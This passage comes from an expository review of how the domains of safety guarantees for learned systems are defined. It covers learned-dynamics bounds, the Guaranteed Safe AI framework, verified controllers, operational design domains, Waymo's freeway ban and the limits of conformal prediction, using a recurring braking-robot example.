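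Let M be the distribution that the flow model has learned. If the proof holds on D_q, then

**Q(failure) ≤ Q(x outside D_q) ≤ (1 − q) + TV(M, P) + TV(P, Q),**

where TV is the total variation distance. Raising q reduces only the first term. A better flow model may reduce the second, but neither affects the third.

Even the first term is hard to make small. For a failure rate below one in 1,000, q must exceed 99.9%. With 10,000 recorded examples, only about ten would lie in the rarest thousandth, which leaves little data for placing the boundary. Abu Zaid and colleagues also describe a check that the classifier has low confidence on atypical inputs. They leave out the last 1% because that region has no outer limit.

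Their experiments used q = 1%, which excludes 99% of the modelled data, and their proofs covered only part of the remaining region. Both verifiers completed the proofs within seconds for networks of up to 15 layers. When the researchers enlarged the region, one verifier reached its 200-second limit on a problem that the other solved in 20 milliseconds.

Abu Zaid and colleagues warn that even the top 1% can contain inputs unlike any real data. With 100 latent dimensions and a Laplace distribution, the ball for q = 1% has a radius of about 78. The total for a typical latent vector is spread over all 100 entries, while a corner of the ball has one entry of 78 and zeros elsewhere. Training almost never produces such a vector, so F may turn it into a meaningless image. Verifiers tend to find counterexamples at these extreme points. A completed proof covers these points too, so it remains valid,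 but including them can make a proof fail for no practical reason. The researchers reduced the problem by choosing a different latent distribution, and they call for more work on it.

### Learned models of motion

The taxi proof uses simple equations for the aircraft's movement. Developers who lack such equations for a robot can train a network to predict its motion. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) derive a region in which they can trust such a network.

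Let w be a robot state together with a control command. The robot's true next state is f(w), where f is unknown, and the learned model predicts g(w). At a recorded point, the developers know both values and can calculate the error. To bound the error at other points, they need to know how quickly it can change as w changes.

A Lipschitz constant L limits this change: between two points a distance d apart, the error f − g changes by at most L·d. For a new point w and a recorded point w̄, the triangle inequality gives

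*‖f(w) − g(w)‖ ≤ ‖f(w̄) − g(w̄)‖ + L·‖w − w̄‖.*

Let e be the largest error at any recorded point in the domain D, and let b be the largest distance from any point in D to its nearest recorded point. Then the error everywhere in D is at most

**ε = L·b + e.**

Here ε is a distance between the predicted and the true next state. Knuth and colleagues illustrate the bound with a one-dimensional system whose true dynamics form a curve, while the learned model is a straight line. On the interval from −1 to 2, L is 0.1919, b is 0.3633 and e is 0.1161, so

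*ε = 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161 ≈ 0.186.*

About 62% of this comes from the model's error on its training data, which only a better model can reduce. The rest comes from gaps between training points, and recording more points would shrink it. Outside the interval, the error may change faster, so the bound no longer applies.

For real planning problems, D is a union of balls of radius r around the training points.

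### Keeping the robot inside the trusted domain

A robot that plans to move along the edge of D might leave it, because its true next state can be up to ε away from the predicted one. The planner therefore uses only points at least ε inside the boundary. It accepts a point if some training point lies within r − ε of it, since a ball of radius ε around the new point then fits inside the training point's ball.

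This test needs r to be larger than ε. Since b is at most r, ε is at most L·r + e, so any r above e/(1 − L) is large enough if L is below 1. In the one-dimensional example, e/(1 − L) is about 0.144. With a radius of 0.3633, the planner could use any point within about 0.177 of a training point.

Small errors could still add up over many steps, so after each step the robot looks for a command that g predicts will take it from its actual position to the next planned one. If such a command exists at every step, the robot never strays more than ε from its plan. The planner checks in advance that these commands will exist and keeps the plan at least ε away from obstacles. The method requires at least as many independent controls as state variables, which rules out many vehicles.

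Knuth and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems and compared it with an ordinary planner that ignored the trusted domain. The table gives the largest deviation from the plan in any run, with corrections switched on.

| System | Bound ε | Planner in trusted domain | Ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Six-dimensional quadrotor | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153 |
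| Robot arm with seven joints | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

The deviations stayed within the bound on all three systems. For the quadrotor, corrections raised the ordinary planner's average maximum deviation from 4.3 to 10.6. Knuth and colleagues take this as a sign that the learned model was highly inaccurate outside the trusted domain.

### L is an estimate from samples

The whole bound depends on L, and nobody can calculate L exactly because f is unknown. Knuth and colleagues estimate it:

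1. They draw many pairs of points from D, calculate how steeply the error changes between the points of each pair, and keep the steepest value.
2. They repeat this to obtain a collection of such maxima.
3. They fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to these maxima and take the limit as their estimate of L.
4. They apply a statistical test of the fit and give up if the fit is poor.
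5. They add a margin, so that the result is at least as large as the true L with a chosen probability.

The method needs three constants, and in the experiments each was large enough with probability 97.5%. The guarantee therefore holds with probability 0.975³, or about 93%. The 7% risk does not grow with the number of runs, because the guarantee holds for every run if all three constants are large enough.

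The 93% depends on assumptions. Knuth and colleagues point out that the theorem behind the Weibull fit applies only in the limit of infinitely many pairs. A finite sample can also miss a small region where the error changes sharply. If such a region makes up one ten-thousandth of D, then 1,000 random points, the number used for the two-dimensional system, all miss it about 90% of the time. The collected slopes would then look like those of a smooth system and could pass the test.

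The estimate also cannot safely be extended beyond D. The braking robot's stopping distance changes with friction at a rate of v²/(2gμ²), where g is gravitational acceleration. At 2 m/s, the steepest rate on dry floors is 0.57 m per unit of friction, at μ = 0.6. Extending that rate to the wet floor's friction of 0.3 would give a stopping distance of at most 0.34 + 0.57 × 0.3 = 0.51 m. The true distance is 0.68 m, because the rate is four times as steep at 0.3.

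A hidden condition causes a different failure. Knuth and colleagues assume that the same state and command always lead to the same next state. If the robot's developers leave friction out of w, the wet floor falls inside the trusted domain even though it changes f. At 2 m/s, a model trained at a friction coefficient of 0.75 would predict a stopping distance of 0.27 m and be off by 0.41 m on the wet floor, however small ε was.

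### An error bound that varies with distance

Using a single ε for the whole domain is wasteful, since the model is usually more accurate close to the data. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, instead calculate a bound for each point. For every training point w_i with error e_i, they add e_i to L times the distance from w_i, and they use the smallest result:

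*‖f(w) − g(w)‖ ≤ min over i of (L·‖w − w_i‖ + e_i).*

If L = 0.1919 and the error at a training point is 0.02, the error bound at a point 0.1 away is about 0.039, compared with the uniform bound of 0.186 in the earlier example.

The planner surrounds each possible path with a tube that contains every position the robot could reach while trying to follow it. The tube widens where the model is less accurate. The planner rejects any path whose tube leaves the trusted domain or touches an obstacle, so its plans tend to stay near the training data.

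Chou and colleagues drop the earlier requirement that the robot have as many controls as state variables. They require only that some controller can make the robot converge on its planned path, and they train a network to help find one. This let them apply the method to a car, a quadrotor and the handling of a deformable object with 22 state variables.

A small r may leave the domain in separate pieces with no safe path between them, but a large r includes states where the model is poor, which increases L and widens the tubes. The method also estimates more quantities from samples than its predecessor, including whether the learned controller converges throughout the domain. The probability of safety is the product of the confidence levels for all these estimates.

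### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs of this general kind for advanced AI systems. In its framework, a guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model. The verifier may provide a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

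The world model is necessary because harm is an outcome. Without one, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain the assumptions implicitly |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
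| 2 | A learned model that produces causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully checked |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they agree with the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world |

One system can combine several levels. The taxi proof, for example, uses roughly Level 1 for the camera images and hand-written equations for the motion.

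Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many learned models are confidently wrong in novel situations. They say developers should assume distribution shift will occur, partly because powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. They therefore want the world model to include its own uncertainty. It can assign probabilities to several competing models, or it can list a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, in which case the verifier must prove safety for all of them. They suggest the second approach for human behaviour because it is too complex for a model to be both accurate and understandable.

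The same approach works for the robot. If the world model allows any friction between 0.1 and 0.9, the robot can always stop within 0.5 m only if its speed stays below about 0.99 m/s. The proof then covers the mopped floor, but the robot has to drive at half its former top speed. The lower limit of 0.1 also needs evidence, which logs from dry floors can't provide.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for a model that may be wrong. Suppose a plan is provably safe in the world model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least

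*(1 − ε)ⁿ.*

The model has a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n of being right at all n steps if its chance of error at each step is at most ε, given that it was right at all earlier steps. If the limit of ε holds only for each step considered separately, the calculation supports only the weaker figure 1 − nε.

The result depends on where ε, the probability that the model is wrong in a given step, comes from. If each step is one run of the braking robot, the 1,000 dry runs suggest that ε is at most 0.003, which gives at least a 97% chance that ten runs are all safe. In the building where a fifth of the runs cross wet floor, ε is 0.2, and the guaranteed chance drops to 11%.

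### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. This works for uncertainty that the developers recognise. But a model that gives a wet floor a probability of one in 6.5 million also includes uncertainty, and its guarantee would still be far too strong.

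They also reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. A critic could answer that people might be unable to inspect the AI's model, and that an AI can cause serious harm with a good model of only a small part of the world. A safety proof may need a much broader model, because it has to cover every effect relevant to the specification.

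Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a strong argument for writing the assumptions down, because regulators and other outsiders can then challenge them, but writing them down does not make any of them more likely to be true. They expect AI systems to take over much of the work of finding proofs, but those proofs would depend on the world model just as much.

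For errors that remain, they recommend checking during operation for signs that the world model is wrong. A self-driving car cannot simply switch off its controller in traffic, so they add a backup system that can bring it to a safe state. The backup would have a smaller safety specification and rely on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

### World models that change during use

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) still describes verified and continually updated world models as a research agenda. Delgrange considers training an agent once and verifying it afterwards inadequate, because the agent and its surroundings keep changing. Instead, the agent would keep estimating how far its world model differs from reality, and the verifier would use that estimate to determine which actions it can still certify.

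Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mainly in the central corridor and then discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there, and none appeared in the training data. Despite the prediction, the verifier should mark the route as uncertified because the model has too little data about it.

Some of the necessary parts exist. Researchers can train world models together with a measured error, and a technique called safe policy improvement allows a change in the agent's behaviour only if it is an improvement under every model consistent with the data. For the shortcut, some of those models would include forklifts, so the technique would rule out the change until the robot had more data. Established versions of this technique need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments. Delgrange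 cites a 2026 extension to deep learning, but it does not yet provide a practical algorithm for choosing actions with the world model.

Delgrange also proposes that a language model write a new world model as a short program whenever the agent meets something unfamiliar. A verifier would check the program and return any counterexamples for correction. Delgrange warns that the generated programs may be inconsistent and that repeated verification may be too slow. The world model's error is also hard to measure, because current methods often assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has already explored every state, and neither is true of a robot that has just found a new shortcut.

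## Can the domain be specified without relying on the data?

Developers can also write the domain down themselves, using geometry, physics or a list of operating conditions. Such a domain can include situations nobody has recorded, but it leaves out whatever they overlooked or could not describe.

### Every image of a simple road

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, verified a network that estimates a camera's position from a picture of a road. The aircraft taxi proof used a generator trained on images, whereas their method, Tiler, uses the rules of perspective. The developer has to supply three things:

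- a state space S, which contains every state of the world that the proof should cover
- an observation process g, which gives the set g(s) of inputs that the network could receive in state s
- a function λ, which gives the correct answer λ(s) for each state

The domain consists of the feasible inputs, meaning every x that belongs to g(s) for some state s in S. The network's error at a feasible input is

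*e(x) = the largest |f(x) − λ(s)| over all states s that could have produced x,*

where f(x) is the network's output. Taking the largest value matters when two states produce the same image, because no network can then be right about both.

In the road scene, the camera is 20 units (about 1 m) above a straight, flat road. Its offset from the centreline ranges from −40 to 40 units (about 2 m either way), and its viewing angle ranges from −60° to 60°. The images have 32 × 32 greyscale pixels. The observation process finds each pixel's brightness by tracing a ray from the pixel to the point where it meets the road or the sky.

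Tiler then works in five steps:

1. Divide the state space into cells of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, which gives 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 cells.
2. For each cell, record the range of correct answers, from l to u. This is simply the cell's own range of offsets or angles.
3. Work out which part of the road each pixel's ray can hit as the camera moves within the cell, and take the darkest and brightest values there. These ranges form a box that contains every image from the cell.
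4. Use a verifier to find the network's smallest and largest outputs over the box, l′ and u′.
5. Bound the error in the cell by the larger of u′ − l and u − l′.

For example, if a cell covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 and the outputs lie between 9.5 and 10.8, the error is at most 0.8.

| Quantity | Proved bound for every feasible image | Largest error found by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 12.66 units (about 63 cm) | 9.12 units (about 46 cm) |
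| Angle | 7.13° | 4.08° |

The offset error is below 2.65 units, or about 13 cm, across 99% of the state space. That percentage measures area, not how often each state occurs. For a camera that spent all its time in the remaining 1%, the only guarantee would be the bound of 12.66 units.

Yang and Rinard trained the network on 130,000 images from the same observation process, with somewhat wider ranges of offset and angle than in the proof. Tiler never uses those images. If they had trained only on offsets between −20 and 20, Tiler could still have computed valid bounds for the whole range from −40 to 40, although the bounds would probably have been much larger. When the domain is chosen independently of the data, a gap in the training data can make the proved error larger, but the proof still covers the gap.

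### What the road specification leaves out

The scene contains one road of fixed width, three painted lines of fixed brightness and a black sky. It has no other vehicles, pedestrians, shadows, rain, bends or worn paint. The camera cannot tilt or change height, and its lens is always clean. Almost any real photograph of a road would fall outside this domain.

Developers could add some of these conditions, but each new quantity multiplies the number of cells. The original calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors. Allowing 100 different camera heights would increase that to about two months at the same speed. Yang and Rinard expect the method to work well when there are few state variables and developers can model the observation process precisely.

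They know of no practical way to tell whether a given image is feasible in their road scene. A program can easily check whether the image lies in one of the boxes, and any image that does closely resembles feasible images. But an image can pass this check and still come from a state that the specification omits. Suppose somebody mounts the camera 20% higher, above a road whose width and lines are 20% larger. At an offset of 36 units, it takes the same picture as the original setup does at 30 units. The network's answer will be close to 30, as proved, so it will be wrong by about 6 units.

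### Proofs from equations of motion

Tiler checks one image at a time, but a controller's safety depends on what happens over many steps. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, NeurIPS 2024) shows how to prove safety for an unlimited time. Its domain comes from equations of motion.

The introductory example is cruise control. One car follows another in a single lane, and a network chooses the follower's acceleration from the gap and the closing speed. The proof has one part about physics and one about the network.

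The physics part applies to any controller. It uses an invariant, a set of states that the car never leaves if it drives correctly, and an envelope, the set of accelerations allowed in each state. Braking as hard as possible is always allowed. Other accelerations are allowed only if the car could still avoid a collision when the controller next acts. Researchers use a theorem prover to show that a car that starts in the invariant and stays within the envelope never hits the car in front. Since each step leads to another state in the invariant, the result holds for a trip of any length.

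For the network part, a verifier checks that the network's choice lies within the envelope for every state in the invariant. Neither part needs recorded trips.

The proof does assume that the car in front drives at constant speed and that the following car can always brake at a fixed maximum rate B. At a closing speed of v, braking takes up v²/(2B) of the gap. If v is 10 m/s and B is 8 m/s², that is 6.25 m. On a wet road where B is only 4 m/s², it is 12.5 m, so a network that starts to brake at 7 m would satisfy the original proof but crash on the wet road. For the braking robot, B equals μg, which falls from 5.9 m/s² at a friction of 0.6 to 2.9 m/s² on the mopped floor. The equations of motion hold on both the wet and dry floors, but somebody still has to measure B or choose a cautious value for it.

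The method also lets developers restrict a proof to the input ranges they trained the network on, but then the domain again comes partly from the training data.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that advise pilots how to climb or descend to avoid a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The domain covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and times of 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft would come that close. The other aircraft was in level flight.

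The researchers obtained a separate result for each of eight possible previous advisories:

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none |
| Do not descend | safe | none |
| Climb or descend at a minimum rate (six versions) | unsafe | 5,259 to 49,428 |

In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at that rate. A near collision follows six seconds later.

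The two safe results depend on the other aircraft flying level. When Teuber and colleagues let it climb or descend, even an incomplete search found counterexamples for both. They also left out the advisory "clear of conflict", so the proofs do not cover cases in which the network wrongly gives that advisory.

A proof attempt can still reveal problems that ordinary testing misses. The researchers trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind, and it performed very well on average. The verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because of unlikely wind disturbances, which test flights in typical wind would rarely have included.

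The method currently works only for small networks. The largest that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU neurons.

### Agreement between independently trained networks

Tiler needs a formula for the correct answer, and the control proofs need one for safe actions. For many tasks nobody has either formula, so *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) proposes checking whether independently trained networks agree.

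They start from the idea that there are many ways to be wrong but that correct answers tend to be similar. They call this the Karenina hypothesis, after the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, in which all happy families are alike. If it is true, networks that agree on unfamiliar inputs are probably right about them.

The developers first choose a domain D, usually a range for each input. For two networks N₁ and N₂ with numerical outputs, the basic measure of disagreement is

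*α = the largest |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| over all x in D.*

To find α, a verifier checks whether any input makes two networks differ by at least some trial value. If so, the trial value goes up, and if not, it goes down, until the search reaches the required precision. (For two of the tasks below, the researchers used a variant that compares outputs of the same sign.) Each network's disagreement score is its average α with all the others. The procedure repeatedly removes the quarter of networks with the highest scores and stops when the remaining scores are nearly equal.

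The verifier searches all of D, including regions without any training data. The limit on disagreement therefore holds for every distribution over D.

An extended version, *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), reports results on four tasks. All the candidate networks had done well under training conditions, so the researchers tested which ones still did well in unfamiliar conditions.

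| Task | Training conditions | Domain to be covered | Candidates | Good in unfamiliar conditions | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | positions from −2.4 to 2.4 | −10 to 10 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| Drive a car out of a valley | positions from −1.2 to 0.6 | −2.4 to 0.9 | 16 | 12 | 5 |
| Control the rate of Internet traffic | initially 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity | up to 8 times | 16 | 7 | 3 |
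| Add two of ten numbers | −10 to 10 | −1,000 to 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

Every network that the procedure kept was good, which is unlikely to be luck. Random selection would have kept only good networks about 2% of the time for the pole, 18% for the car, 6% for Internet traffic and 8% for addition. The chance of it doing so in all four tasks is about 1 in 60,000.

When the researchers replaced the verifier with faster methods, such as a gradient-based search or a sample of 1,000 inputs, the procedure sometimes kept bad networks.

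### Does agreement mean that the networks are right?

If two networks differ by α on an input with one correct answer, at least one of them is off by α/2 or more. In the addition task, even the good networks among those removed differed by 180 on average, measured at the input where each pair disagreed most. In a pair that differs by 180, at least one network must be off by 90 or more somewhere in the domain.

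Agreement between two networks doesn't prove that either is right, because both may make the same mistake. Suppose the braking robot's developers train ten networks on the dry-floor logs to predict stopping distance from speed. On the mopped floor, all ten still agree, but the true distances are much longer than they predict. Friction is not one of their inputs, so no search over those inputs can reveal the problem.

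The procedure can work even when most candidates are bad. In the pole-balancing task, 11 of the 16 networks were bad, but they failed in different ways. If they had shared one mistake, for example because of the same gap in their training data, the procedure might have kept them and removed the good ones. It also cannot recognise when all the candidates are bad.

Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that the selected networks are correct. The method also assumes that the task has only one good solution, and it requires developers to know the input ranges in advance. The four results are good evidence that agreement can help developers choose between networks. But the researchers could confirm each choice only because they could simulate the unfamiliar conditions, which developers cannot do for a condition they haven't thought of.

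### Writing an operational design domain

In engineering practice, the written domain is usually the operational design domain (ODD). The concept comes from the car industry, where an ODD typically lists road types, weather and times of day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it for individual machine-learned components.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe how developers can write an operational design domain (ODD) for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD can limit the aircraft's position, speed and weather conditions, and it can also limit the brightness and contrast of the images or specify what they must show. Geometry connects some of these limits, because the aircraft's position determines where the runway appears in the image.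 Other limits, such as "light rain", are harder to translate into pixel values.

EASA (2026) lists its current texts in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI dates from March 2024, and the proposed Issue 3 from 3 June 2026. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). EASA wants evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain. It also asks how developers ensured that their data were representative, and whether validation included abnormal conditions and edge cases.

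*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that EASA's guidance also requires the ODD to provide the framework for selecting, collecting and preparing data. Developers therefore write the ODD first and then collect data to match it, instead of deriving it from existing data. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) notes that EASA specifies certain properties of an ODD but gives developers no format or method for writing one.

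For cars, the relevant standard is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". Bensalem and colleagues explain that it covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, but the design performs too poorly or the specification is incomplete. Older standards such as ISO 26262 cover hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 distinguishes known from unknown hazardous scenarios, and developers are supposed to reduce both. Bensalem and colleagues criticise existing standards for giving only high-level principles and no concrete methods.

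### When a condition is missing from the list

Suppose the robot's ODD allows level indoor floors and speeds up to 2 m/s. An auditor finds that the 1,000 logged runs cover the full range of speeds and many types of building, so the data represent every condition the ODD lists. But the ODD doesn't mention water, which means the mopped floor is within it. The robot is therefore allowed to drive on that floor at full speed, although no logged run was on a wet floor.

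If the developers add "dry floors only" to the ODD, it excludes the mopped floor. But the robot cannot measure friction, so someone or something else has to keep it off wet floors. (Monitoring an ODD during operation is a separate problem from specifying it.) Alternatively, the developers can add wet floors to the ODD and collect data on them. For either option, someone must first recognise that water matters.

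Even if a specification lists every important condition, the data may miss many combinations of those conditions. Ten conditions that can each take three values have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and 1,000 runs can cover fewer than 2% of them. The data may include plenty of rain and darkness but no rain at night. A requirement for representative data is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which combinations matter.

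### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published an analysis of its safety record on public roads. The analysis runs through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove about 271 million miles without a human driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of an 82% reduction. Together, these numbers imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

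TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study also found fewer crashes for Waymo, with 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. This is strong evidence that the cars were safer on average in the places and conditions where they drove. But an average can hide local differences, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

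On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Another had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including those outside California, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

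The ban is consistent with the 82% figure. According to Fortune, Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. Even serious failures in a rare condition would have little effect on the average. Suppose one mile in 100,000 ran through a construction closure, and the cars had an injury crash on one in every 100 of those miles. This would add about 27 crashes to the 185, and the overall reduction would still be about 79%.

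The incidents show that the cars repeatedly had trouble with construction closures, but not how often they handled them correctly or whether closures were missing from Waymo's training data or its ODD. Waymo knew about the condition by November at the latest. According to KQED, its cars had driven into construction zones in May, and restrictions and corrective actions had followed. Adding a condition to the list does not ensure that the system can handle it.

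A mileage record describes past driving. It is not a formal guarantee, because it does not specify a domain in which a limit on future failures must hold. One could calculate a statistical bound from it, and with 185 crashes the sampling error in the crash rate is only about 15% either way. But that bound would apply to future driving only if the software, roads and traffic conditions stayed the same, and Waymo can change the software by updating its cars and the roads by opening a new service area.

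California responded by narrowing the domain. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit. KQED reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

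## What does conformal prediction promise about a new situation?

Conformal prediction lets developers work directly from recorded outcomes when they can neither write down a domain nor model the world. The method, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered, replaces a model's single answer with a prediction set, a range of possible values that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It works with any model, however inaccurate, and with any data distribution P. The guarantee is statistical, so its domain is P, and it covers a new situation only to the extent that the situation comes from P.

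### The algorithm

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs calibration data, which are held-out examples that played no part in training. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out in four steps:

1. Train a model on one part of the data and choose a score s(x, y), a number that is large when the outcome y is unusual for the input x. A common choice is the distance between y and the model's prediction.
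2. Compute the scores of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort the scores. The threshold q is the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the allowed miss rate.
4. For a new input x, return every value y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Conformal prediction doesn't need a model for the braking robot, because the stopping distance can serve as the score. Suppose the developers use their 1,000 dry runs as calibration data and choose α = 0.01. Then (1 − α)(n + 1) is 990.99, so the threshold is the 991st smallest stopping distance. If that is 0.32 m, the prediction set for the next run contains every distance up to 0.32 m, and there is at most a 1% chance that the robot will need more than that.

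With too few calibration runs, k is larger than n, so no k-th smallest score exists. The threshold is then infinite, and the prediction set contains every possible value. For α = 0.01, this happens with fewer than 99 runs.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short version of the proof.

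Put the new score together with the n calibration scores, and assume that no two are equal. Every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is at most q exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, which means that its rank is k or lower. Therefore

**P(new score ≤ q) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.**

For the robot this is 991/1,001, or just over 99%. Ties can only raise the probability.

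The proof does not depend on how good the model is. A poor model makes large errors, which give large scores and therefore large prediction sets. The proof relies on only one claim about the new case, that its score is equally likely to have any rank. If the next run is at 2 m/s on the mopped floor, the robot needs 0.68 m, which is more than in any logged run. The new score is then certain to rank 1,001st, so the argument fails.

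### What the 99% refers to

The 99% is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected and all the new runs P might produce. Statisticians call it marginal coverage. Each situation counts towards the average in proportion to how often it occurs, so rare situations barely affect it. If one run in 10,000 under P took place on a wet floor, every wet run could exceed the threshold and together they would make up only a hundredth of the 1% of runs allowed to exceed it.

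Developers usually calibrate once and keep the threshold for all later runs, so they care about the coverage probability of that particular threshold, which depends on the calibration sample they happened to draw. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a known result: with continuous scores, the coverage probability given the calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − v and v, where v is α(n + 1) rounded down. For the robot, the parameters are 991 and 10. The mean is 99.0%, but about 46% of calibration sets give a threshold with coverage below 99%, and one in twenty gives a threshold with coverage below about 98.4%. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) also notes that the prediction sets miss too often for about half of all calibration samples.

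A stricter threshold solves this problem. If the developers take the 996th smallest distance instead of the 991st, they can be 95% confident that the threshold they actually hold reaches 99%. (This is a PAC bound, and it comes from the binomial distribution of the number of failures.)

Someone about to send the robot down a particular corridor wants to know the probability that the prediction is right in that state. This is the conditional coverage probability, and the marginal coverage probability does not determine it. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions can be right for 95% of all patients and for none of those under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients.

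### Why no method can guarantee every state

Barber and colleagues restate an impossibility result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. If a method guarantees a conditional coverage probability of 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the distribution, its prediction sets have infinite expected length at almost every input whose individual probability is zero. This is true even for well-behaved distributions.

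The robot's speed shows why, because it is continuous and no calibration run has exactly the same speed as the next run. Lee and Ren (2025) point out in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* that the data therefore contain no information about how outcomes vary at that exact input. A band of speeds around the next run's speed can be so narrow that 1,000 runs almost always miss it. Two distributions can agree everywhere outside that band, while inside it stopping distances are ordinary under one and a kilometre long under the other. Logs that miss the band look the same under both distributions, so the method returns the same set. To be valid for the second distribution, that set must contain one kilometre with a probability of nearly 99%. The same argument works for any other distance, so the set has to be unlimited.

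Physics rules out such a jump in stopping distance. Barber and colleagues mention methods that approach conditional coverage as the sample grows, assuming that outcomes change smoothly with the input. The guarantee then depends on that assumption as well as the data.

Running split conformal prediction with the miss rate αg instead of α keeps the miss rate at or below α in every group that makes up at least a share g of the population. This works because the miss rate within such a group is at most the overall miss rate divided by g. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can give the same guarantee with sets that are substantially smaller on average.

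To protect every group that makes up 10% of runs, the robot's developers need a miss rate of 0.1%, which sets the threshold at the longest of the 1,000 logged distances. To protect every group that makes up 5%, they need a miss rate of 0.05%, which makes the threshold infinite. Wet floors have a share of zero under P, so this method does not protect runs on them.

### Groups that the developers choose in advance

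Weaker guarantees are possible if the developers name the groups beforehand, and Lee and Ren review several. For the simplest, the developers divide the inputs into a fixed number of bins and calibrate a separate threshold in each. With α = 0.01, every bin needs at least 99 calibration runs to get a finite threshold, so the robot's logs have enough runs for at most ten bins.

A bin for wet floors would contain no runs, so its threshold would be infinite. This is correct, because the logs contain no data that could limit wet stopping distances. But the robot cannot measure friction, so its software would assign a wet run to the bin for its speed and apply the threshold computed from dry runs.

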